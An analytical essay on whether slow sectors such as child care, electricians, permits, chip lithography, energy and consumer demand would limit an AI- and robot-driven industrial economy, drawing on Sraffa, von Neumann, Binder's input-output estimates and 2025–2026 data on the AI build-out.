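A slow sector holds back a fast one when the fast one needs the slow sector's output and has no cheap substitute. The need can be indirect, since a robot factory that buys no copper still depends on copper mines if its motor supplier does. A slow sector that sells only to consumers may take most of their spending and pull measured growth down towards its own rate, but it doesn't deprive the fast sector of any input. Step 4 of the argument for gradual change infers slow growth in capability from slow GDP growth. We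 can check that inference by asking of each slow industry whether the fast sector depends on it in this way.

### Basics and luxuries

The economist Piero Sraffa made a similar distinction in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). A basic commodity is used, directly or indirectly, to produce every other commodity. Energy is a plausible example. A non-basic commodity is used to produce only some of the others, or none. *Basics, Non-Basics and Joint Production* explains that the distinction mattered to Sraffa because only the production methods for basics help determine prices and the rate of profit.

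One of Sraffa's examples is a slow luxury, a kind of bean that uses up most of its own harvest as seed. *Listen to Sraffa's silences* (Sinha 2012) explains that the rate of profit on such beans can't exceed the surplus of harvest over seed. If 100 beans yield 110, growers earn at most 10 percent. Suppose machine makers earn 100 percent. A higher bean price doesn't help the growers, because their seed costs more too. They can match the machine makers only if the price of beans relative to machines rises by about 82 percent every year. This extreme Baumol effect would not change the machine makers' return.

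### An economy that produces its own inputs

Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, asked how fast an economy can expand when its industries make one another's inputs. John von Neumann was a mathematician, and he first presented the paper at a Princeton seminar in 1932. In his model, each process turns one bundle of goods into another over a fixed period. The economy grows by a factor α per period if, for every good,

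total output ≥ α × total input.

He assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, that labour and natural resources are unlimited, and that people reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life. He then proved that technology alone determines the maximum α, which equals one plus the interest rate in equilibrium.

In a small example economy, robots last one year, and each can spend it either mining 8 tonnes of metal or building 4 new robots from 4 tonnes. The economy starts with 100 robots and 200 tonnes of metal. Fifty robots turn the metal into 200 new robots while the other 50 mine 400 tonnes. Both stocks have doubled, so α is 2, and no other way of dividing the work can sustain faster growth.

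If the economy also makes marble statues, each of which takes a sculptor ten years, α is still 2, because neither robots nor metal require statues. The same would be true if a statue took a thousand years. Consumers can slow the economy only by taking robots and metal out of it. If they take a quarter of each year's output, perhaps to haul marble, the economy grows by 50 percent a year instead of doubling. If they take half, it stops growing. A luxury that machines can't help make does little to slow growth, because it diverts few machines.

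Electricians can limit robot production if a person must wire every robot. If there are 1,000 electricians who can each wire 100 robots a year, the economy can't make more than 100,000 robots a year. If production starts at 100 robots a year and doubles every year, it reaches that limit at the tenth doubling.

Von Neumann's original model left no room for pure luxuries because he assumed, for technical reasons, that every process uses or produces at least a tiny amount of every good. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, economists relaxed this assumption in 1956, requiring mainly that each process use some input and that some process produce each good. Even so, an input needed only in tiny amounts can limit production. If every robot needs a gram of an irreplaceable material whose supply can't grow, that supply limits robot production, however little each robot uses.

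Unlimited labour looks like a much bolder assumption. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, note that the classical economists also treated workers as something the economy produces. In the simplest version of the classical theory, the population grows to meet a growing economy's need for workers, and the workers' food counts as an input. But people can't multiply as fast as machines might. Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview, puts the ceiling on human population growth at about 4 percent a year, because pregnancy and childhood take time. If factories could build robots to do all the work, von Neumann's assumption about labour would become roughly true.

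### Child care, electricians, permits and chip lithography

Today's industry depends on child care because parents who work in chip factories need somebody to look after their children. Von Neumann's model would count that care among the workers' necessities. Child care stops being an input only when industry no longer uses human workers. Binder is referring to that later stage when he argues that the growth of automated industry doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters, doctors or lawyers.

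Shulman similarly says that a humanoid appearance is "really not relevant to this core industrial loop". He is referring only to looks. A robot that builds power stations still has to be strong and reasonably dexterous, though perhaps less dexterous than a person. Binder observes that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

Shulman also doubts that child care would remain a human job. A robot nanny could be available day and night, unlike any one person. If incomes are roughly equal, a parent has to work about an hour to pay for an hour of another person's care. Many parents might stop hiring people once the robot was better at the job. The supplier test doesn't depend on this prediction.

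Electricians are part of the loop until machines can do their work. Shulman considers a world in which nobody manages to build capable robots. AI would then supply the expertise and people would do the physical work, with the AI seeing and hearing through their phones. He expects a very large expansion that would end once every worker was doing this kind of work.

Binder argues that automation eases this kind of shortage by freeing workers for the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects somebody to have automated the last task by then too. This arithmetic holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is more plausible for pulling cable under an AI's instructions than for high-voltage work that requires a licence. A shortage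 of electricians could therefore slow the start of a build-out even if it didn't limit the eventual size.

Building permits aren't products, but a factory can't open without them, so they pass the supplier test. Shulman acknowledges that rich countries restrict building heavily. In New York and San Francisco, housing sells for several times what it costs to build. He replies that China and Dubai have built cities very quickly, and that places allow more building when the payoff is higher. Binder expects factories refused in one US state to go to another, and whole industries to move abroad if a country bans them.

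Both treat one site as a good substitute for another. This is reasonable for a solar farm or a warehouse, but less convincing for a plant that relies on a particular cluster of suppliers, or for a country that can't import advanced chips. One government's refusals slow its own industry, but to slow the whole loop, governments would have to refuse together or control something every site needs.

Chip lithography may be a slow sector that can hold back faster ones. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Shulman says the Dutch lead in making these machines and that their cooperation is very important to American export controls. AI needs the chips, robots need the AI, and extra steel or electricity can't make up for a missing lithography machine. A slow lithography industry would therefore limit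 the production of chips, AI and robots, however small its share of GDP.

How slow it has to be is less clear. Shulman argues that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, usually expand far below the technical limit. New plants are risky when future demand is uncertain, and new staff take a long time to train. TSMC said in 2023 that AI chips brought in 6 percent of its revenue and that it expected a share in the teens within five years, which Shulman thought too cautious. AI that supplied expert engineering would ease the training problem, and very high returns would make the risk worth taking. He notes that some makers of complex products have grown by 30 to 50 percent a year for many years. That is quick for a company but slower than doubling every year, and industries that depended on such a company for an irreplaceable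 input couldn't outgrow it for long. (Which parts are actually scarce in the current build-out is a separate question.)

### Who would want so many machines?

An industry can have every input it needs and still not grow if nobody wants more of what it makes. Firms build machines in order to sell things, so they may have no reason to keep building them if consumers spend nearly all their money on nannies and live music.

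The best objection to the supplier test is that a slow sector can hold back a fast one by limiting demand for its output, and this is sometimes correct. In the strict-pairs version of Coey's economy, programmers don't need houses to write code, but lack of demand still keeps code output from more than doubling. In Shulman's more extreme example, a society that cares only about hours spent with the original *Mona Lisa* would have little use for factories.

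Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without labour, but making consumer goods still requires labour. If people always save the same share of their income, the stock of machines grows exponentially even though scarce labour holds back consumption. But the fixed saving rate simply assumes that people keep investing, whether or not it benefits them.

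In Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990), people choose how much to save. Machines make machines, while consumer goods require both machines and something in fixed supply, such as land. The amount of land affects how much people consume but not the growth rate. A tax on consumption doesn't change the growth rate either, but a tax on investment lowers it. This matches Sraffa's view that the effect of a tax depends on whether it falls on a basic or a non-basic good.

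Rebelo set the elasticity of substitution between machines and land at exactly one, so consumption in his model can grow forever. With an elasticity below one, consumption has a ceiling and the objection is much stronger. The new calculation below assumes an elasticity below one and uses labour as the fixed input.

A machine that works in the machine industry adds A machines a year, after replacing any that wear out. Consumer goods require machines and a fixed amount of labour, with an elasticity e below one. People discount the future at rate r, so they prefer consumption now to the same consumption later. The long-run growth of the machine stock then follows in four steps:

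1. Owners who keep their machines in the machine industry earn a return of A a year, counted in machines.
2. As consumption approaches its ceiling, it almost stops growing, and people are willing to invest for a return of r, counted in consumption.
3. The two returns are consistent only if the price of a machine, in terms of consumption, falls at a rate of A − r a year.
4. Wages level off, so machines get cheaper relative to labour at the same rate, and producers of consumer goods use e percent more machines for every 1 percent fall in price.

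So in the long run,

growth rate of the machine stock = e × (A − r).

At A = 0.69, with continuous compounding, the machine stock could double every year if machines only made more machines. This is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. With e = 0.5 and r = 0.03, the machine stock grows at a rate of 0.33 and doubles about every two years, even though consumption has almost stopped growing.

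The table follows this economy over 30 years. Machines and labour start with equal shares of consumer spending. When a person's consumption doubles, a little extra consumption becomes worth a quarter as much to them as before. With that assumption, the stock of machines grows at its long-run rate from the start. Machines' share of spending includes both purchases of new machines and consumers' payments for the services of existing ones.

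| Year | Machine stock | Consumption | Machines' share of spending | Growth of real GDP, chained, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 66% | 22% |
| 10 | 27 | 1.93 | 7% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 735 | 1.997 | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| 30 | 19,900 | just under 2 | 0.01% | 0.003% |

In year 10, real GDP grows at an ordinary rate for a rich country while the machine stock continues to double every two years. By year 20, measured growth is close to zero, but the machine stock is still doubling. Real GDP doesn't quite triple over the whole period.

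People keep building machines because they cost almost nothing, but the benefit becomes very small. In year 20, doubling the machine stock would raise consumption by only about 0.07 percent. The harm from using land that people wanted for something else, or from disturbing people nearby, could easily outweigh that gain, and the model leaves out all such harms. It also assumes that people never tire completely of consumption and that they can replace some labour with machines. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, the stock takes more than ten years to double, and at zero, the case of strict pairs, it doesn't grow in the long run. Limited consumer demand therefore need not stop the machine industry, but consumer demand alone is a weak reason to expect tens of thousands of times as many machines.

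The result fails if making machines also takes scarce labour. Suppose labour is initially a twentieth of the cost of a machine, and the elasticity in the machine industry is also one half. Even an unlimited number of machines could then raise the industry's yearly output only twentyfold. Workers from other industries could raise this ceiling but not remove it. The industry would end up adding about the same number of machines every year, so the growth rate of the stock would fall towards zero.

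Rebelo states the general condition for permanent growth without increasing returns or outside technological progress. The economy must have a "core" of capital goods that it can produce without using fixed inputs, either directly or indirectly. Other capital goods can depend on scarce land or labour without stopping growth.

No real industry strictly meets this condition, because every factory stands on land. How much that matters again depends on the elasticity. If machines could replace labour more easily in the example above, with an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling on yearly machine output would be 160,000 times the starting level instead of 20. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with an elasticity of one and land earning 5 percent of income, full automation would let output grow at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would support growth of about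 20 percent. They doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit soon, because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

### Buyers who want capacity for its own sake

Governments and firms have reasons to want more machines even when another one adds almost nothing to consumption. A government may want factories because they could make weapons, and a firm may want them to keep up with a rival. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for these reasons.

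Suppose a state starts with 1 percent of the machines in the economy above and uses everything they produce to build more. Its stock doubles every year, while everyone else's doubles every two years. After about 13 years the state owns half of all the machines. By year 20 its stock is nearly a million times its original size, but the new machines it builds make up only about 3 percent of GDP because machines have become so cheap. Real GDP is growing by about 2.4 percent a year, nearly all of it because of the state's programme. The cap on measured growth is temporary in this case, because the state's share of spending keeps rising by roughly 3 percent a year. After about a century, measured growth would be close to 20 percent a year.

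This reasoning applies better to states than to firms. A firm's shareholders eventually want dividends they can spend, whereas a government that fears its neighbour may keep building as long as the neighbour does. Voters could still object, or the two governments could agree to stop.

The state must also be able to make or buy everything its machines need. A government with excellent robot factories but no source of advanced chips could reinvest all its output and still run out of chips for its robots.

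## How fast a self-supplying industrial economy could grow

Von Neumann proved that an economy whose industries supply one another has a maximum growth rate, but he didn't estimate it. Binder estimates that if AI and robots could do all the work in the United States, output could double roughly once a year. No economy has ever run this way, and Binder says nobody knows whether AI that capable will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

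### From purchase records to a growth rate

An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy electricity and ore. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the latest detailed US tables, which cover 402 industries in 2017, along with companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

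He sets out the calculation in a longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Divide each industry's purchases by its output. This gives a recipe, such as the cents' worth of steel and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of machinery. Binder can do this for 398 industries.
2. Add the capital that each industry needs and the rate at which it wears out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4 percent. Binder also adds roads, water systems and public power plants, which the figures for private capital leave out.
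3. Replace the workers. A $30,000 robot working day and night does the physical work of about four full-time employees. An eight-chip server, which costs about $425,000 with its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130. Robots and data centres become two more industries with recipes of their own.
4. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together if everything left after running costs and repairs goes into new capital.

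With a single industry, the last step is a division:

growth rate = (output − materials − wear) / capital.

Suppose a factory produces $100 of goods a year from $50 of materials, loses $5 to wear, and needs $75 of capital. If it reinvests the remaining $45, it can grow by 45/75, or 60 percent a year with continuous compounding, so it doubles in about 14 months. With 400 industries, the same balance has to hold for every product at once, so that none runs short.

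In the fastest-growing mix of output, construction rises from today's 4.7 percent to 19.5 percent and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, while robots and data centres together take only about 2 percent. The actual US economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital. Extra factories would also be of little use without people to staff them.

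The table gives doubling times in months, worked out from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

| Assumption | Today's operating hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and data centres at their estimated cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
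| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 for buildings | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. The final row uses a standard economic model of how much people save, which roughly halves the growth rate. Binder's essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, but that figure seems to leave out construction delays. With those delays and the costlier mining in the table, the same economy would double in a little over two years.

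Other rich countries' tables give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, including the United States, using coarser data. He excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures were unreliable. Doubling times for the rest ranged from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

### The first doubling takes longer

The United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines and metals, to grow as fast as possible. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly this mix could change if full automation arrived today. He groups the economy into 71 sectors and imagines a planner who decides what to build at each moment, while consumption and net exports stay at today's level.

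Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because they are a small part of today's economy. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large sector and power stations need a lot of capital. With plants running at today's hours, utility output doubles after 4.3 years, again 1.9 years later, and then 1.5 years after that. Running plants day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. If people saved only 30 percent of output and new capital took a year to come into use, the first doubling would take just under seven years.

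Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, because people are using most of those buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

Robots are a minor constraint. With plants running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares these figures with an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

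Consumers might barely notice a boom at first, or might notice it mainly as inflation. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive for a while, and more people might work in factories.

The transition model also gives a rough deadline for automating the last human tasks. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder thinks production could grow twentyfold before workers run short. That is a little over four doublings, which would take six to nine years at the pace of his model, not counting construction delays. If people had to do one task in five, production would run short of workers after growing fivefold, which would take four to seven years. The model can't show whether engineers would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

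### Why Binder counts output instead of GDP

Binder's tables are in dollars, but he uses dollars as units of quantity. A dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed amount of steel. If steel had cost twice as much that year, the recipes would contain different figures but describe the same factories, and the maximum growth rate would be the same. (This is exact only if each industry makes one uniform product.)

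The choice of prices doesn't affect the growth rate of total output either, once the economy has reached its fastest-growing mix. Steel, machines and power stations all double together, so output doubles whatever prices a statistician uses to add them up. In the economy of houses and code, the choice of prices mattered because code grew much faster than houses.

Measuring growth by GDP would bring the problem back, because GDP also includes haircuts, child care and concerts, which might hardly grow. Suppose the products of the industrial loop double in a year and everything else grows by 2 percent. Real GDP grows by 51 percent if those products make up half of spending, and by 4 percent if they make up a fiftieth. Their share would depend on prices that nobody can predict, because automation on this scale would change them drastically. Binder is trying to estimate the number of new machines,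 which is the same in both cases.

During the transition, even physical output is hard to summarise, because machinery grows much faster than electricity and the economy has no single doubling date. Binder reports electricity because every industry needs energy.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, reached a similar doubling time a year earlier with much simpler arithmetic. They call it a "rough research note" and describe three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, watching through phones or other sensors and advising each on what to do. Later, robots replace the workers and robot factories build more robot factories. Eventually, atomic-scale machines build almost anything physics allows.

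*The Industrial Explosion* estimates the gain from AI-directed labour by multiplying three factors. Better advice makes workers about twice as productive, better management makes firms three times as productive, and office workers who take up manual jobs double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which the paper rounds to 10. Its summary puts this tenfold gain "within a few years".

This is probably too optimistic. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder draws a much less optimistic conclusion from the evidence on management. An American plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. The rest of the gap comes from factors such as location, pricing and errors in the data. Most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so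 there aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce worldwide. Making ten times as many goods would also take far more electricity, unless factories became much more efficient, and doubling the electricity supply even once takes about four years in Binder's transition model.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the first doubling in the robot stage would take about a year. The first estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth, so it would need about two years to reproduce that capital. Running factories day and night under AI management could reduce this to a year or less. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Having to build the factories that make the robots lengthens the doubling time to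 one or two years, and free AI engineering shortens it to about one.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between output and capital, which they trust more than the humanoid estimate. Their appendix is also more cautious than their main text, ending with a first doubling time "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Faster growth does have precedents, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times. But each of those industries was small and could draw on the rest of the economy for materials and workers. An industrial loop that had outgrown the rest of the economy couldn't do that.

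Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They suggest robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks, as fruit fly and rat populations can. But fruit flies don't have to make steel or chips, so how fast they multiply is weak evidence of how fast machines could rebuild a whole industrial economy.

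### What the yearly doubling depends on

Binder's most important assumption is that AI can do all the work in the industries that produce goods. He argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some remote jobs require real-time control and spatial reasoning. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, which he calls "a claim about technology rather than economics".

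In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, because an input-output table can't show whether AI will become able to do the work the table covers.

The economy's doubling time is not very sensitive to the price of AI and robots. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time at today's operating hours would rise from 15 months to about 25. But Binder's figures rely on an estimate of human brain performance whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In the discussion below Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepted that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much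 computing, though he expected the cost to keep falling.

Binder's main estimate of growth assumes that production methods stay fixed, and he thinks this makes it too low. When he relaxes the assumption in Part 3, output doubles every four to eight months. An automated mining company, for example, needs no offices or staff lunches. Old methods also become attractive once labour is cheap. The methods used in 1947 allow growth more than twice as fast as those of 2017, because factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery. Several of these gains depend on figures that Binder describes as uncertain. Construction delays also matter more at such speeds. If the economy doubles every six months, it quadruples in the year it takes to build a factory.

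The model assumes constant returns, meaning that twice as many mines, mills and power stations produce twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because it relies on applying models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Ten doublings would make the industrial economy about a thousand times larger. Returns clearly fall in metal mining, for example. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital to mine, because miners would have to dig poorer ore. He finds that this barely slows growth, since mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

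The calculation leaves out land because the capital tables cover only equipment and structures. That is a reasonable simplification for the first few doublings in a large country. After five doublings, the industrial economy would be 32 times larger, and its factories and solar panels could be competing with farms and homes for space.

**Energy.** Oil is a much tighter limit than metal. Building five times today's stock of capital with current methods would take more oil than remains in the ground. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate. Binder therefore models an economy that runs on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Ignoring construction delays, its output doubles in about 18 months, compared with 11 months for an economy that still uses fossil fuels. A reader of Part 1 objected that four hours of storage is far too little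 for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

Doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel, as the third row of the table above does, therefore seems too small an adjustment for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Such an economy would more plausibly take nearly two years to double, even if it reinvested all its output. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take more than three years.

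In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar system for fast growth. Its panels are thin plastic films that last one year instead of 25, and the whole system, including storage and long-distance power lines, takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Nobody yet makes some of its key materials at scale, so it is better to treat the design as an estimate of what physics might permit.

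**Permission.** Binder's faster scenarios in Part 3 assume that permits take no time. Slow permits alone would make little difference. Even if each building tied up capital for an average of two years before it became useful, Binder's fossil-fuelled economy would still double in about a year and a half. Refusing permits would matter more, though the refusal might have to be nearly universal. In a simplified version of the transition, Binder supposes that investors put just 0.1 percent of GDP a year into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output still doubles in about 12 years. This works only if such a small economy can make or buy everything it needs, and a government that opposed it could try to cut off its supplies.

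**Demand.** Another reader of Part 1 asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy kept doubling. Others replied that arms races and ideological building projects have no natural limit. The reader answered that these are special cases and not how economies normally develop. Binder estimated a maximum growth rate, which is how fast owners could add machines if they wanted to, so the estimate doesn't settle this dispute.

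**Imported inputs.** Binder treats the economy as closed. American factories import many of their parts, but the main calculation assumes that the country could make all of them itself, using the average recipes of US industry. The transition model keeps existing trade but requires domestic factories to supply all the growth. Assuming domestic supply is generous for the most advanced chips, which American companies buy largely from Taiwan.

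A reader of Part 1 suggested that these chips could be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder replied that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long construction times. He was sceptical of a chip bottleneck, but said he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that his model might miss one hidden inside a larger sector. The model averages inputs over each sector, so it can't reveal a shortage of one machine that only one company knows how to make. The reader remained unsure whether even enormous spending could rapidly expand such a complicated industry, and thought chips might become the limit by the fourth doubling if not the first.

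## What chip and data-centre construction still needs from the rest of the economy

The AI build-out of 2025 and 2026 is far less self-sufficient than the economy in Binder's model. American technology companies import most of their chips and servers and power them from public electricity grids. They pay for this with money from advertisers, shoppers, software customers and lenders. Only some of these suppliers can expand quickly.

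### Compute has grown much faster than GDP

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. By January 2026 it was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are paying for much of the expansion. In January 2026 they planned to spend a little over $640 billion on buildings and equipment that year. By October they had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

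The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The rate was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), so growth over the year to the third quarter was much lower than 4.3 percent.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
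|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | 200% |
| OpenAI's data-centre power | 2025 | 200% |
| Four firms' capital spending | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 84% |
| US real GDP | Year to third quarter of 2026 | about 2% |

The four firms' planned spending for 2026 is about 2.2 percent of US GDP. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 1.31 percent, even with Oracle included. These shares are only a rough guide to AI investment, because the firms spend some of the money abroad or on things unrelated to AI, and lease data centres that other companies paid to build.

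Spending equal to 1.3 percent of GDP that grows by three quarters in a year would add about one percentage point to growth if all the AI equipment were made in the US. Some of it is imported, and GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians add a new server to investment and then subtract it if it came from abroad. ColoradoBiz gives the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds roughly $500 to US GDP. If three quarters of the AI equipment is imported, the contribution to growth falls from one percentage point to a quarter of a point.

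In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) ran a fuller version of this calculation on the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. He assumes that 75 percent of the increase above the earlier trend is imported, including nearly 90 percent of computers but only 10 percent of construction. In his simulation, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. Adding the rise in AI-related share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the effect to 0.6 percent. He leaves out productivity gains from using AI.

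Other estimates vary widely. Gizmodo reports that Goldman Sachs's chief economist said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, thinks the country would "basically be in a recession" without data centres, according to Columbia Business School. Federal Reserve economists attribute 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth to AI, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Their measure includes software, much of which Americans write. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports were about equal in the third quarter, so they roughly cancelled out.

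AI hardware's share of spending is rising, so the low estimates aren't evidence of a Baumol cap. Making the hardware also adds to GDP in Taiwan and South Korea, and imported chips compute as fast as domestic ones.

### Chips and memory

In the first five months of 2026, the United States imported about $90 billion of computer equipment, chips and other electronic components from Taiwan, up from about $20 billion in the same months of 2024, according to Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition*. Waugh calculates in *Trade in AI-Related Products* that goods used to build and run AI infrastructure made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods grew by 73 percent from 2023 to 2025, while all other imports grew by 3 percent.

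An advanced chip plant takes several years to build and equip, and it can't open without lithography machines from ASML. Customers can shorten the wait by committing to purchases years ahead, which makes it safer for chip makers to expand. At the end of September, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, though that total includes other purchases, such as energy. AI engineering could also help, but ASML would have to expand as well. Export controls or a conflict over Taiwan could make the shortage worse.

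Memory is already scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes this memory as "becoming a binding constraint as models scale". It is a type of DRAM, and Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030.

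The quickest way to make more high-bandwidth memory is to switch over production lines that make ordinary memory, which leaves less for phones and laptops. Higher prices encourage the switch, but they also mean that a dollar buys less hardware, so some of the 84 percent rise in capital spending reflects higher chip prices. Memory makers are also taking a larger share of AI budgets because they can't expand fast enough. This resembles the musicians' rising share in the string quartet example, except that a server can't run without memory.

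### Power, workers and permission

In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, blaming delays in "third party capacity deliveries". It had the money for this capacity, but suppliers had not yet delivered it.

A data centre needs a large power connection, and a new one often takes years. Companies can burn gas on site instead, but by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines were also waiting several years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic shortened the wait by arranging to use five sites belonging to developers that already had access to power, permits and people who could manage construction. The sites had room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Three of the developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, came from bitcoin mining.

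Buying access to sites already connected to the grid works while there are enough of them. All the world's AI chips needed 10 gigawatts of electricity at the start of 2026, which would be a small part of the nearly 500 gigawatts the United States uses on average. Data centres can outbid other users for some time. After five doublings, though, AI would need 320 gigawatts, and most of that would have to come from new power stations. Automation would help build them, but even in Binder's fully automated economy the first doubling of electricity output takes about four years.

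Construction workers are easier to find than the size of the boom suggests. In June 2026, spending on data-centre buildings was running at $68.3 billion a year, only about 0.2 percent of GDP. That was $21.5 billion more than a year earlier, while spending on all other private construction had fallen by $101.6 billion. Furman finds that, after adjusting for costs, construction of offices and warehouses was down 13 percent and construction of factories 22 percent. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. The AI boom may have contributed to these declines by pushing up interest rates.

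Many of the workers these projects no longer need can pour concrete or lay pipes for data centres. Electricians are a tighter limit, because an apprenticeship takes four or five years. Higher pay can attract electricians from other work and other states long before new ones finish training. AI guidance might shorten the training where licensing rules allow it. Building fewer factories could cause shortages later, since some of the unbuilt ones might have made transformers or other data-centre equipment.

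Permits depend on governments, so neither money nor automation can replace them. A government can also pause projects, as Texas did in August 2026. Binder expects companies to respond by moving to another state, but that requires another site with power, so a local pause does more damage when such sites are scarce.

### Who pays

The four firms can just about pay for the present level of investment themselves. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment and generated $498 billion in cash from operations, according to a Turkish financial site's report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Their spending rose 93 percent in a year, while their cash from operations rose 24 percent. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

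Large US technology firms are borrowing to fill the gap. They issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four firms and Oracle issued $218 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

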